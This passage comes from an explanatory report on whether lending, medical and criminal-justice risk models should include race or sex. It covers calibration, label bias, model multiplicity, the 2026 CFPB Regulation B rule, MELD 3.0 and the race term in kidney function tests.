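Suppose that 40% of people with the borrower's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the borrower's neighbourhood. Taking the neighbourhood into account changes the odds that the borrower is Black from 40:60 to 120:60, so the estimated probability rises from 40% to 67%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

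Coots and colleagues used these probabilities as weights, so a loan to this borrower would count as 67% of a loan to a Black borrower and 33% of a loan to a white one. The platform estimated gender from first names in a similar way. It could not estimate race for 14.6% of borrowers or gender for 17%. The results were similar when the researchers instead assigned each person to the most likely group.

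Errors in the estimates tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the true return on loans to Black borrowers is 7.5%, but a fifth of the lending the audit attributes to them went to white borrowers, whose loans returned 8.6%. The audit would find a return of about 7.7% for Black borrowers and understate the gap. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can make racial disparities look much smaller than they are.

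But the errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method assigns higher probabilities to Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, so these borrowers get more weight in the results. If people in such neighbourhoods default more often whatever their race, the audit attributes some of the effect of neighbourhood to race. The aware model has the same weakness because it received the estimated probabilities rather than actual race. Part of its gain may come from information about surnames and addresses. A model given applicants' self-reported race could therefore change approvals by more or less than three points.

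Regulators face the same limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer credit law, and the Department of Justice have used this method to look for discrimination by lenders.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the 2026 rule

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress later extended the Act to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, according to the legal organisation Democracy Forward. Lenders may not use these characteristics against applicants and, outside mortgages, generally may not collect them.

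Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised disparate impact from 1977, under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a policy that had a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need which the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

The two prohibitions can conflict for a lender whose blind model is miscalibrated. Coots and colleagues point out that charging women too much for their risk could count as disparate impact, but adding gender to the model to correct the prices would be disparate treatment. The lender would have to find another input that explained the difference.

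On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the Bureau's main reason is that the Act, unlike some other antidiscrimination laws, has no wording that provides for disparate impact. The law firm Winthrop reports that the Bureau also notes that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate-impact claims are available under every antidiscrimination law. The change follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

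The Bureau had never taken this position before, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposed rule, most of them opposed, but adopted it unchanged. The consumer group NCLC argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the Bureau under three earlier administrations.

The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Lenders could openly consider race or sex in these programmes to help such groups, but the new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use a characteristic such as age or religion if they have evidence that each participant would otherwise be denied the credit because of it, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes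 Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Volkova's (2026) *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* reports that in August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May, arguing that the Act permits disparate-impact claims and that the Bureau therefore had no authority to eliminate them. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists their objections, which cover the effects test, the limits on special-purpose programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. They say the old ban stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when choosing where to open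 branches or advertise.

The rule remains in force while the cases continue. The first group of plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and the last written arguments in that case are due on 12 January 2027. The publication expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the Bureau.

### The checks that remain on blind models

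Lenders still may not use race or sex in their models. They also may not choose or apply a neutral input as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a group. This would probably prohibit using the guessed gender that worked well in the Home Credit simulation, because the lender would be deliberately building a proxy to change how it treats women.

There are now fewer legal checks on unintended errors. The Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate-impact claims, as Cooley notes, but because it concerns housing, it would not cover most unsecured personal loans like those in the audit. If a blind model accidentally overcharges a woman for one of these loans, she has to rely mainly on state law.

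State protection varies and is disputed. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. This is close to the conflict that Coots and colleagues describe. However, lenders can sometimes reduce a disparity by searching for a less discriminatory model that does not use race.

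A lender or state regulator can still run the profit test, because the test requires only repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's group. But a lender that finds it is overcharging women is not allowed to add gender to its model, and where only the revised Regulation B applies, it no longer has to justify the error or look for another way to correct it.

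## Race and sex in medical risk scores

US law does not stop doctors from using a patient's race or sex to estimate risk, and many medical risk scores include one or both. Unlike a high risk score in court or at a bank, a high medical score usually leads to a test, a drug or an earlier operation, so a model that underestimates a group's risk can deprive that group of care. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did this because it predicted cost instead of illness. A score that predicts illness can also underestimate a group's risk if it leaves out race or sex.

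### Screening for diabetes

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, which can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes if doctors do not find it early. Screening takes time and money, so doctors recommend it only for people with at least a moderate risk. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a risk threshold of 1.5%, based on earlier research into who benefits.

Researchers fitted two models to national health survey data from 2011 to 2018, covering about 18,000 adults. The blind model used age and body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height. The aware model also used race and ethnicity. The blind model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients, while the aware model did neither.

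For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, the blind model estimates a risk of 1.15% and recommends no screening. Yet close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes, so this patient should be screened. For a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, the blind model estimates 1.9% and recommends screening, although only 1.3% of similar patients have the disease. Overall, the blind model misses nearly 14% of Asian patients who would be expected to benefit from screening. It also recommends screening about 9% of White patients for whom the expected burdens of the test outweigh its expected benefits.

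Adding other inputs does not easily fix this. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) built a larger race-blind model that used sex, waist size, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and several other inputs. The model was still miscalibrated by race.

### How much the better predictions are worth

Coots, who also led the lending study, and her colleagues then asked how much patients would gain from the aware model. They set the cost of screening at one unit, including time off work, and the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70 units. The expected gain from screening someone with risk *p* is

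70*p* − 1.

This is zero when *p* is 1/70, or about 1.4%, which is close to the recommended threshold. If one unit is $100, screening the Asian patient in the example is worth about $40 (70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 units), and screening the White patient loses about $9.

| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
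| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The average gain across the whole population is small, about $1.50, because most people are far enough from the threshold to get the same advice from both models, and those near it have little to gain or lose from screening. Coots and colleagues conclude that the benefit may not justify using race if doing so also causes harm, such as reducing patients' trust in medicine.

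Even when the average loss is small, some people can lose more. The 16% of Asian patients whose advice changes gain about $48 each, and the rest gain nothing. If the blind model wrongly turned away 160,000 of every million Asian patients, and 2% of those turned away had diabetes, it would miss 3,200 cases. The researchers assume that finding a case is worth the same for everyone. They got similar results with other values, but acknowledge the gain would probably be larger if the value differed by race.

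Other studies also find large errors in prediction but small losses in benefit. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) examined diabetes models fitted to the records of 477,558 patients, 94% of them white. Models without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients, but adding it raised the benefit to Asian patients by only about 0.3%.

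In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), Coots and colleagues applied their method to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people got the same advice with or without race. In deciding whether to recommend statins for heart disease, using race was equivalent to correctly treating two more people in every 10,000, in addition to the 388 treated correctly without it. The study assumed that existing models that use race were accurate, and averaged their predictions over race to produce the predictions without it. It therefore estimates the benefit of using race if those models are accurate, but does not test whether they are.

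The argument is weaker when care is scarce. Suppose a health system could afford statins only for the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease, which would raise the threshold from 7.5% to 12%. People just below 12% would benefit substantially from the drug, so they would lose much more from a wrong prediction. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then increase the benefit per 10,000 Black patients by about 80 units, from 533 under the blind model. Some Black patients would receive statins in place of Hispanic, Asian and White patients at lower risk.

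### Predicting whether colorectal cancer will return

After surgeons remove a colorectal tumour, doctors decide how closely to monitor the patient in case the cancer returns. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models for this decision using the records of 4,230 patients in southern California. Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other racial and ethnic groups.

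The blind model was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its predictions for them were too close together, too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. The calibration slope, the usual measure of this problem, should be 1. It was 1.51 for Black patients and fell to 1.09 when the model included race and allowed the effect of race to vary with cancer stage.

The researchers also tested a rule that gives close monitoring to anyone with a predicted risk above 5%. The table shows the share of recurrences the rule would miss and its net benefit as a percentage of the most any rule could achieve.

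| Group | Missed, blind | Missed, aware | Net benefit, blind | Net benefit, aware | Net benefit, monitor everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Using race changed how many recurrences the model missed in each group, but barely changed the total. Based on each group's size and recurrence rate, each model missed about 34 people. The race-aware model missed about three fewer Hispanic patients, five fewer Asian patients and one fewer Black patient, but about ten more White patients. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about any one group.

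The case for the aware model is weaker when judged by net benefit, which also counts needless monitoring. With the aware model, net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for White and Black patients. If the model had estimated everyone's risk more accurately, net benefit should have risen in every group, apart from chance. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone had a higher net benefit than using either model.

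Khor and colleagues also tried giving every input a different weight for each race, and fitting a separate model to each group. Both approaches can correct errors that a constant for race cannot, but here they reduced overall accuracy. With only 490 to 937 patients in each minority group, the models probably fit chance patterns.

### When family history is poorly recorded

Race can also help a model account for differences in the quality of medical records. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with the disease (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one. Yet Black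 participants developed the cancer slightly more often, which suggests that their family histories were less complete.

Among White participants, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74%. Among Black participants, it made almost no difference.

A made-up example shows how this distorts a blind model's predictions. Suppose 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients have an affected relative, which doubles their risk from 1.5% to 3%. White patients' records are complete. The second-to-last column gives Black patients' risk if half of their real family histories are missing from their records, and the last column gives it if their records are unrelated to their real family histories.

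| Family history in the record | White patients | Black patients, half missing | Black patients, unrelated to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3% | 3% | 1.65% |
| No | 1.5% | 1.58% | 1.65% |

A race-blind model trained mainly on White patients' data would underestimate risk for Black patients with no recorded family history, and in the last column it would also overestimate risk for Black patients with one. A race-aware model can correct both errors by including a constant for race and a second term that lets the weight on a recorded family history differ by race.

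In the real data, a family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for White participants. For Black participants, the second term reduced this multiplier to about 1.02 (1.80 × 0.564). Among people with no known family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants.

This aware model was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, compared with 66.1% under the blind model. The aware model was hardly better at ranking people, though. If we pick one person who developed cancer and one who did not, it gives the first a higher risk 61.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the blind model.

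Missing family histories probably explain only part of the result. In the example, losing half of them raises the risk among patients with no recorded history by only about 5%, and a recorded history is as informative as before. It would become uninformative only if many recorded histories were also wrong or something else differed between the groups. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded family history in other ways and when they added income, education and insurance. They accept that the higher odds for Black participants probably also reflect differences in screening, access to care and environment.

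*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024) selected inputs separately for European Americans and African Americans, and included family history only in the model for European Americans. This is consistent with the findings of Zink and colleagues, although a model can also omit an input because the sample is too small to detect its effect.

### Points for female sex on the liver waiting list

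The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), the score that ranks Americans waiting for a liver transplant, has included sex since 13 July 2023. It uses laboratory tests to estimate how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant. Scores run from 6 to 40, and sicker patients get priority.

Earlier versions of the score used creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have the same creatinine level as a man but worse kidneys. The score treated them as equally ill. According to Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, this understated women's risk of death by up to 2.4 points.

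The original MELD score did not use sex, but it may have widened the gap between women's and men's transplant rates. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites research in which women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below it afterwards.

The new version, MELD 3.0, adds 1.33 points for women. It also adds albumin, a blood protein, and caps creatinine at 3 milligrams per decilitre instead of 4. The transplant network created a separate field for the sex used in the calculation. Plasencia (2025), in *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, explains that a patient recorded as male at birth can choose "female" in this field if, for example, she takes feminising hormones. This suits the purpose of the points, because hormones can change muscle mass.

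The table compares the years before and after the change. The first two rows come from Plasencia, and the last two come from a study of patients at several transplant centres, which UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises.

| Outcome | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 years of active waiting | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 years of waiting | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
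| Chance of a transplant within 90 days | 46.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Survival to 90 days | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |

Women's access to transplants clearly improved relative to men's. Women's transplant rate rose much more, but men's rose too, so MELD 3.0 cannot explain all of the increase among women. Whether women caught up depends on which patients are counted. UPMC excludes patients who had extra priority for special reasons when they joined the list, and still finds women behind.

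The evidence on deaths is less encouraging. AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* quotes Allison Kwong, who helped develop MELD 3.0, as saying that men and women now have the same transplant rates and waiting-list mortality. But Plasencia finds that women were still significantly more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant, and Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that the new score did not close the survival gap. In their data, women's 180-day survival was 0.95 percentage points below men's before the change and 0.51 points below afterwards. The gap narrowed because men's survival fell more than women's.

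It is also unclear whether the improvement in access will last. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) followed 60,159 candidates until September 2024 and found that women's early gains faded. But UPMC reports signs that the gap was still shrinking in the second half of the first year.

Height may explain much of the remaining difference. A liver from an average donor can be too large for a small patient, and extra points do not change this. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between men and women disappeared. MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points regardless of height and gives short men none. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of candidates could reduce the disparity. They also suggest replacing creatinine with a better estimate of kidney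 function. Together these changes would address the two problems for which the score now uses female sex as a proxy.

### What race stands for

Race is harder to replace because it can stand for several things at once. It may indicate ancestry, and so gene variants that are more common in some populations. It may also reflect stress, poor diet, exposure to pollution, or access to doctors and screening. In the study of family history, it partly reflected the quality of the records. A model can use race to predict disease without identifying which of these matters.

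Where a direct measure exists, it is usually better than race. "Asian" covers people with very different ancestry, diets and incomes, and a model that uses only this label gives them all the same adjustment. A genetic test or a record of past screening can distinguish between them. A direct measure also stays useful when conditions change. If Black patients gain better access to screening, a race term fitted to old records will be out of date, but the effect of a recent screening may not change much. A direct measure can also point to a remedy, such as offering a missed screening.

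Direct measures can be expensive to collect, and doctors may record them less reliably for some groups. Family history, a fairly direct measure of inherited risk, was uninformative for Black participants in the study by Zink and colleagues. The larger blind model for diabetes also shows that a long list of plausible measures may not replace race. Khor and colleagues note that race has been replaced in some clinical models without loss of accuracy. Where this is not yet possible, they regard using race as a practical short-term solution that does not remove the causes of the disparity.

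Using race can also make a model worse when its labels are biased. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one of two equally ill racial groups, a model that uses race to predict diagnoses will recommend less care for that group. The diabetes studies are less affected by this problem because the survey included laboratory tests.

### The present debate

US hospitals have largely stopped using race to estimate kidney function, and the American Heart Association has released equations that predict heart disease without it. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internal medicine doctor welcomes new race-free heart disease guidelines. The doctor describes finishing a long visit and then having to guess or ask whether the patient was "Black, White, or other" when prompted by the computer. Studies of the accuracy of models that use race do not measure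 this burden.

Research on breast cancer supports keeping race in at least one risk score. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (2025) examined a model that helps decide how often women have mammograms and whether they need additional scans. The model was well calibrated for every group when it included race, but without race it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others.

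The aware model flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did. As with colorectal cancer, a better-calibrated model missed more cases in some groups. Part of the study's case for the aware model is that advanced cancer is more common among Black and Hispanic women than among Asian women.

In the 2025 study by Coots and colleagues, leaving race out of the older heart disease equations underestimated Black patients' risk. This does not settle whether the new equations are a mistake, because the study only averaged race out of an existing model. The association's researchers fitted new equations with additional inputs, which may capture some of the information that race provided.

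### The federal rule on decision tools

A 2024 US rule requires health care providers and insurers that receive federal money to check the tools they use for discrimination. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers tools that support decisions about patient care, including risk calculators and software, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* adds that it covers paper flowcharts.

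The rule does not ban aware models, but organisations must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use a protected characteristic as an input and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). The duty to search therefore covers MELD 3.0 but not a diabetes score that leaves out race and underestimates Asian patients' risk. Only the rule's general ban on discrimination applies to that score, so a hospital could check all its aware tools without ever examining it.

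On 22 October 2025, a federal court struck down the 2024 rule only where it extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The US health department (HHS) lists the affected provisions in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026). The section on decision tools is not among them, and HHS confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. On 1 June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination by race, age and disability, and the sex discrimination provisions that the court left in place.

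## When leaving the attribute out gives better results

The federal rule on decision tools requires hospitals to give the closest scrutiny to tools that use race or sex, and some of those tools need that scrutiny. Adding the attribute can make decisions worse if the records exaggerate a group's risk. It can also widen the gap between groups while barely improving accuracy, or introduce a correction supported by weak evidence into a formula.

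### How a model mistakes policing for risk

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants have identical files, and 30% of each group would commit an offence if released. The police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, so they catch 60% of the Black offenders and 40% of the white ones. The recorded rearrest rates are then 18% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants.

An aware model trained on these records predicts a risk of 18% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. The six-point gap comes entirely from policing. If the court detains anyone whose predicted risk is above 16%, it detains every Black defendant and releases every white one, although the two groups are equally likely to offend. A blind model predicts 15% for everyone, so the court releases them all.

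An auditor who checked calibration would wrongly prefer the aware model. Its predictions match the arrest records exactly in both groups, while the blind model's are three points below the records for Black defendants and three points above them for white defendants. The check is misleading because it compares the predictions with the same biased records. Better calibration is a reason to prefer an aware model only if the recorded outcome is accurate.

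Real files differ, and if they include the defendant's neighbourhood, a blind model can use it as a proxy for race and reproduce much of the false six-point difference. A designer who withholds race because of label bias therefore has to think about neighbourhood too.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when a designer should leave an input out because of label bias. Many designers give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. That generally works if the recorded outcome is accurate or contains only random errors, but it can fail under label bias. The paper's main example is neighbourhood, but the mathematics applies equally to race or sex.

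Research in Seattle found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. Other researchers used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after they accounted for how much people actually sped.

Heavy policing distorts people's past records as well as their future ones. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, and the police make an arrest for half of offences where the first person lives and a quarter where the second lives. Suppose also that anyone's chance of reoffending is 20%, plus 2.5 percentage points for each past offence.

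| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of offending again | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of arrest for a new offence | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of rearrest | 15% | 10% |

A model that predicts rearrest from both inputs gives the first person a risk of 15% and the second a risk of 10%, which wrongly ranks the safer person as more dangerous. If the model uses only the number of arrests, and equal numbers of people live in each area, it predicts 12.5% for both. These predictions don't identify the safer person, but they avoid the ranking error.

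To state the condition generally, let *Y* be the true outcome, *X* the inputs the model already has, and *Z* the input under consideration. Let *Ŷ* be the prediction of the recorded outcome from *X* and *Z* together. Adding *Z* changes the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

*V* − 2*C*,

where *V* is the variance of *Ŷ* among people with the same *X*, and *C* is the covariance of *Ŷ* with *Y* among those people, both averaged over *X*. *V* measures how far the new input spreads the predictions apart, and it is never negative. If *C* is zero or negative, adding *Z* cannot help. When *Z* enters the model as a simple weighted term, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a designer should leave it out if, among people with the same *X*, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and the true outcome in the other.

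When an attribute divides otherwise identical people into two groups, the formula implies that adding it improves predictions of the true outcome only if the real difference in risk has the same direction as the recorded difference and is more than half as large. For example, if Black defendants' recorded risk is 10 points higher than that of white defendants with the same files, adding race helps only if their real risk is more than five points higher. If it is less than five points higher, assuming no difference is a smaller error than assuming the recorded 10 points.

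Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county and fitted two models to predict rearrest. One used age and the number of earlier arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers had no record of undetected offences, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The data could not establish which assumption was true, so a designer would need to find that out before choosing between the models.

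Their second experiment had a better measure of the true outcome. It used a synthetic version of the hospital data behind Obermeyer's study, in which medical cost was a proxy for need. Both models predicted cost, one from 150 inputs and the other from 128, leaving out race, sex, age and past costs. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because the smaller model left out 22 inputs at once, and removing past costs may explain most of the improvement. Predicting illness directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, is a more thorough fix wherever records of illness exist.

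### Many models with almost the same accuracy

Even when the records are correct, several models can be about equally accurate on them and still make different decisions about many people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity.

The reason is that decisions near the threshold are almost as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose a model selects everyone whose chance of success is above 50%. Selecting someone with a 52% chance is right 52% of the time, and rejecting them is right 48% of the time, so reversing the decision lowers accuracy for that person by only four points. If 10% of the population have a 52% chance, rejecting them all lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points. But if they are all women, and women are half the population, the share of women selected falls by 20 points.

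*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) argues that withholding the attribute is an easy way to find a fairer model among those of similar accuracy. It measures fairness by disparate impact, in the computer-science sense of a gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

They are especially wary of adding the attribute to logistic regression, a common statistical model that adds up a weighted score *z* and converts it to a probability:

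probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A version of the model that uses the attribute adds a fixed amount to *z* for everyone in one group. That amount has the most effect on probabilities near 50%, where many decisions have their threshold. In the paper's example, adding 0.75 raises a 90% chance to 95% but a 50% chance to 68%. The model can therefore turn a modest difference between groups into a large difference in decisions.

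Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with US census data from New York. They used people's level of education, with or without their sex, to predict whether they earned at least $50,000 a year. The boosted trees in the last row combine many small decision trees, so they can model a different effect of education for men and women.

| Model | Men predicted to earn $50,000 | Women predicted to earn $50,000 | Accuracy |
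|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Boosted trees with sex | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

With sex included, logistic regression required men to have an associate's degree and women to have a master's degree for the same prediction. Removing sex lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point, but the gap went from 26.5 points in favour of men to six points in favour of women, because women were more likely to have advanced degrees. About a third of the original gap came from the fixed amount that logistic regression adds for sex, since the more flexible trees had a gap of 17.7 points. The rest reflected a real difference in the data. Women earned less than men with the same education, so the model without sex overestimated women's incomes.

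The main experiments used more inputs and three large datasets:

| Data | People | Predicted outcome | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, income | 1.66 million | Income of at least $50,000 | Sex, race |
| US census, employment | 3.24 million | Being in work | Sex, race |
| Swiss job seekers | 69,372 | At least six months' work in the next two years | Gender, citizenship |

Höltgen and Oliver trained logistic regression and boosted trees with and without each sensitive attribute. Leaving the attribute out never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and in some runs it slightly raised it. The gap in favourable decisions between groups shrank by about 15% to 80%. Withholding race reduced the gap by around 20% in the census data, and withholding sex produced the largest reductions. The effect appeared even with millions of records, so a shortage of data does not explain it.

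These findings are relevant to the search for less discriminatory models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a proposal to require developers to search for such models and explain their choice. Trying the model without the attribute is a simple first step because it requires no special method for reducing the gap.

### Austria's job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service planned to use a model to decide which unemployed people to offer expensive training. The model sorted job seekers by their predicted chance of finding work, and the service would reserve the training for the middle group. People in the lowest group, with less than a 25% predicted chance of working for at least six of the next 24 months, would not get it.

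The published formula lowered the predicted chances of all women and lowered them further for women with care obligations, but it did not lower them for men who cared for relatives. It put 5% of women in the lowest group, compared with 3% of men. Officials responded to complaints of discrimination by saying that the model reflected people's real chances in the labour market. The controversy repeatedly delayed the system, and Höltgen and Oliver report that the service had not put it into practice.

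They could not get the Austrian data, so they approximated the system with records from German-speaking Switzerland. The table shows the share of people their models would exclude from training. The last column is the chance that a model correctly ranks a person who found enough work against one who did not.

| Model | Men excluded | Women excluded | Gap | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
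| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 69.7% |
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 68.0% |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 68.0% |

Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, removing gender from the boosted trees would exclude 22 fewer women and six more men from training. Whether this is a better use of training depends on who benefits from it. The Austrian system assumed that people with middling chances of finding work benefit most, but Höltgen and Oliver point out that this is hard to establish from records of past job seekers. Someone with poor chances may gain more from a course than someone who would have found work anyway.

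### Why the two sides read similar results differently

Similarly, in the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, including race and gender barely improved the ranking of borrowers but changed who got a loan. Coots and colleagues emphasised the blind model's errors in estimating risk, whereas Höltgen and Oliver would emphasise that the blind model approved more Black applicants with almost no loss of accuracy.

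Part of the disagreement is over the standard of fairness. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have the same file, but the men have a 28% chance of finding work and the women 24%. If job training requires a predicted chance of at least 25%, an aware model excludes all the women and none of the men. A blind model predicts 26% for everyone and excludes nobody. The blind model therefore achieves equal decision rates, while the aware model produces the largest possible gap. But the aware model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, while the blind model overstates women's chances by two percentage points and understates men's by two.

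Neither measure is enough to decide what to do. The women are only one point below the cut-off, so offering them places wastes little if the benefit of training changes gradually with a person's chances. It would waste more if the men's chance were 60% and the women's 10%.

Advocates of aware models also object more broadly to judging models by decision rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that popular mathematical constraints on fairness often harm the groups they are meant to protect, and can leave every group worse off. A rule that required a hospital to screen equal shares of two groups with different rates of disease could do this. Höltgen and Oliver do not require equal rates, but they prefer a smaller gap in decision rates when it reduces accuracy only slightly. They also advise designers to test models both with and without the sensitive attributes, and warn against withholding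 attributes by default in medicine, where the benefits of using them may be greater. They did not compare withholding with other remedies, such as separate thresholds.

A blind model may harm a small group even if its overall accuracy falls by less than 1%. The Austrian dispute, however, is about how predictions are used, not about errors in the records. If employers discriminate against women, women really do have a lower chance of finding work. Taking this into account could make the predictions more accurate, but using them to deny women training could leave women worse off.

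### The race term in kidney tests

The decisions in the two census datasets are simulated, but American medicine has removed race from tests in use. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that include race. The best-documented case is the estimate of kidney function.

Doctors calculate this estimate from creatinine, the waste product that also made women on the liver waiting list appear healthier than they were. In 1999, researchers added an adjustment for Black patients. The adjustment was based partly on studies with few Black participants and partly on a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). A version published in 2009 multiplied every Black patient's estimate by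 1.159, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

The adjustment mattered most near the thresholds for treatment. Patients can start building up time on the US transplant waiting list when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. For example, the adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so she had to wait until her kidneys deteriorated further. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the race-based equations contributed to delays in seeing kidney specialists.

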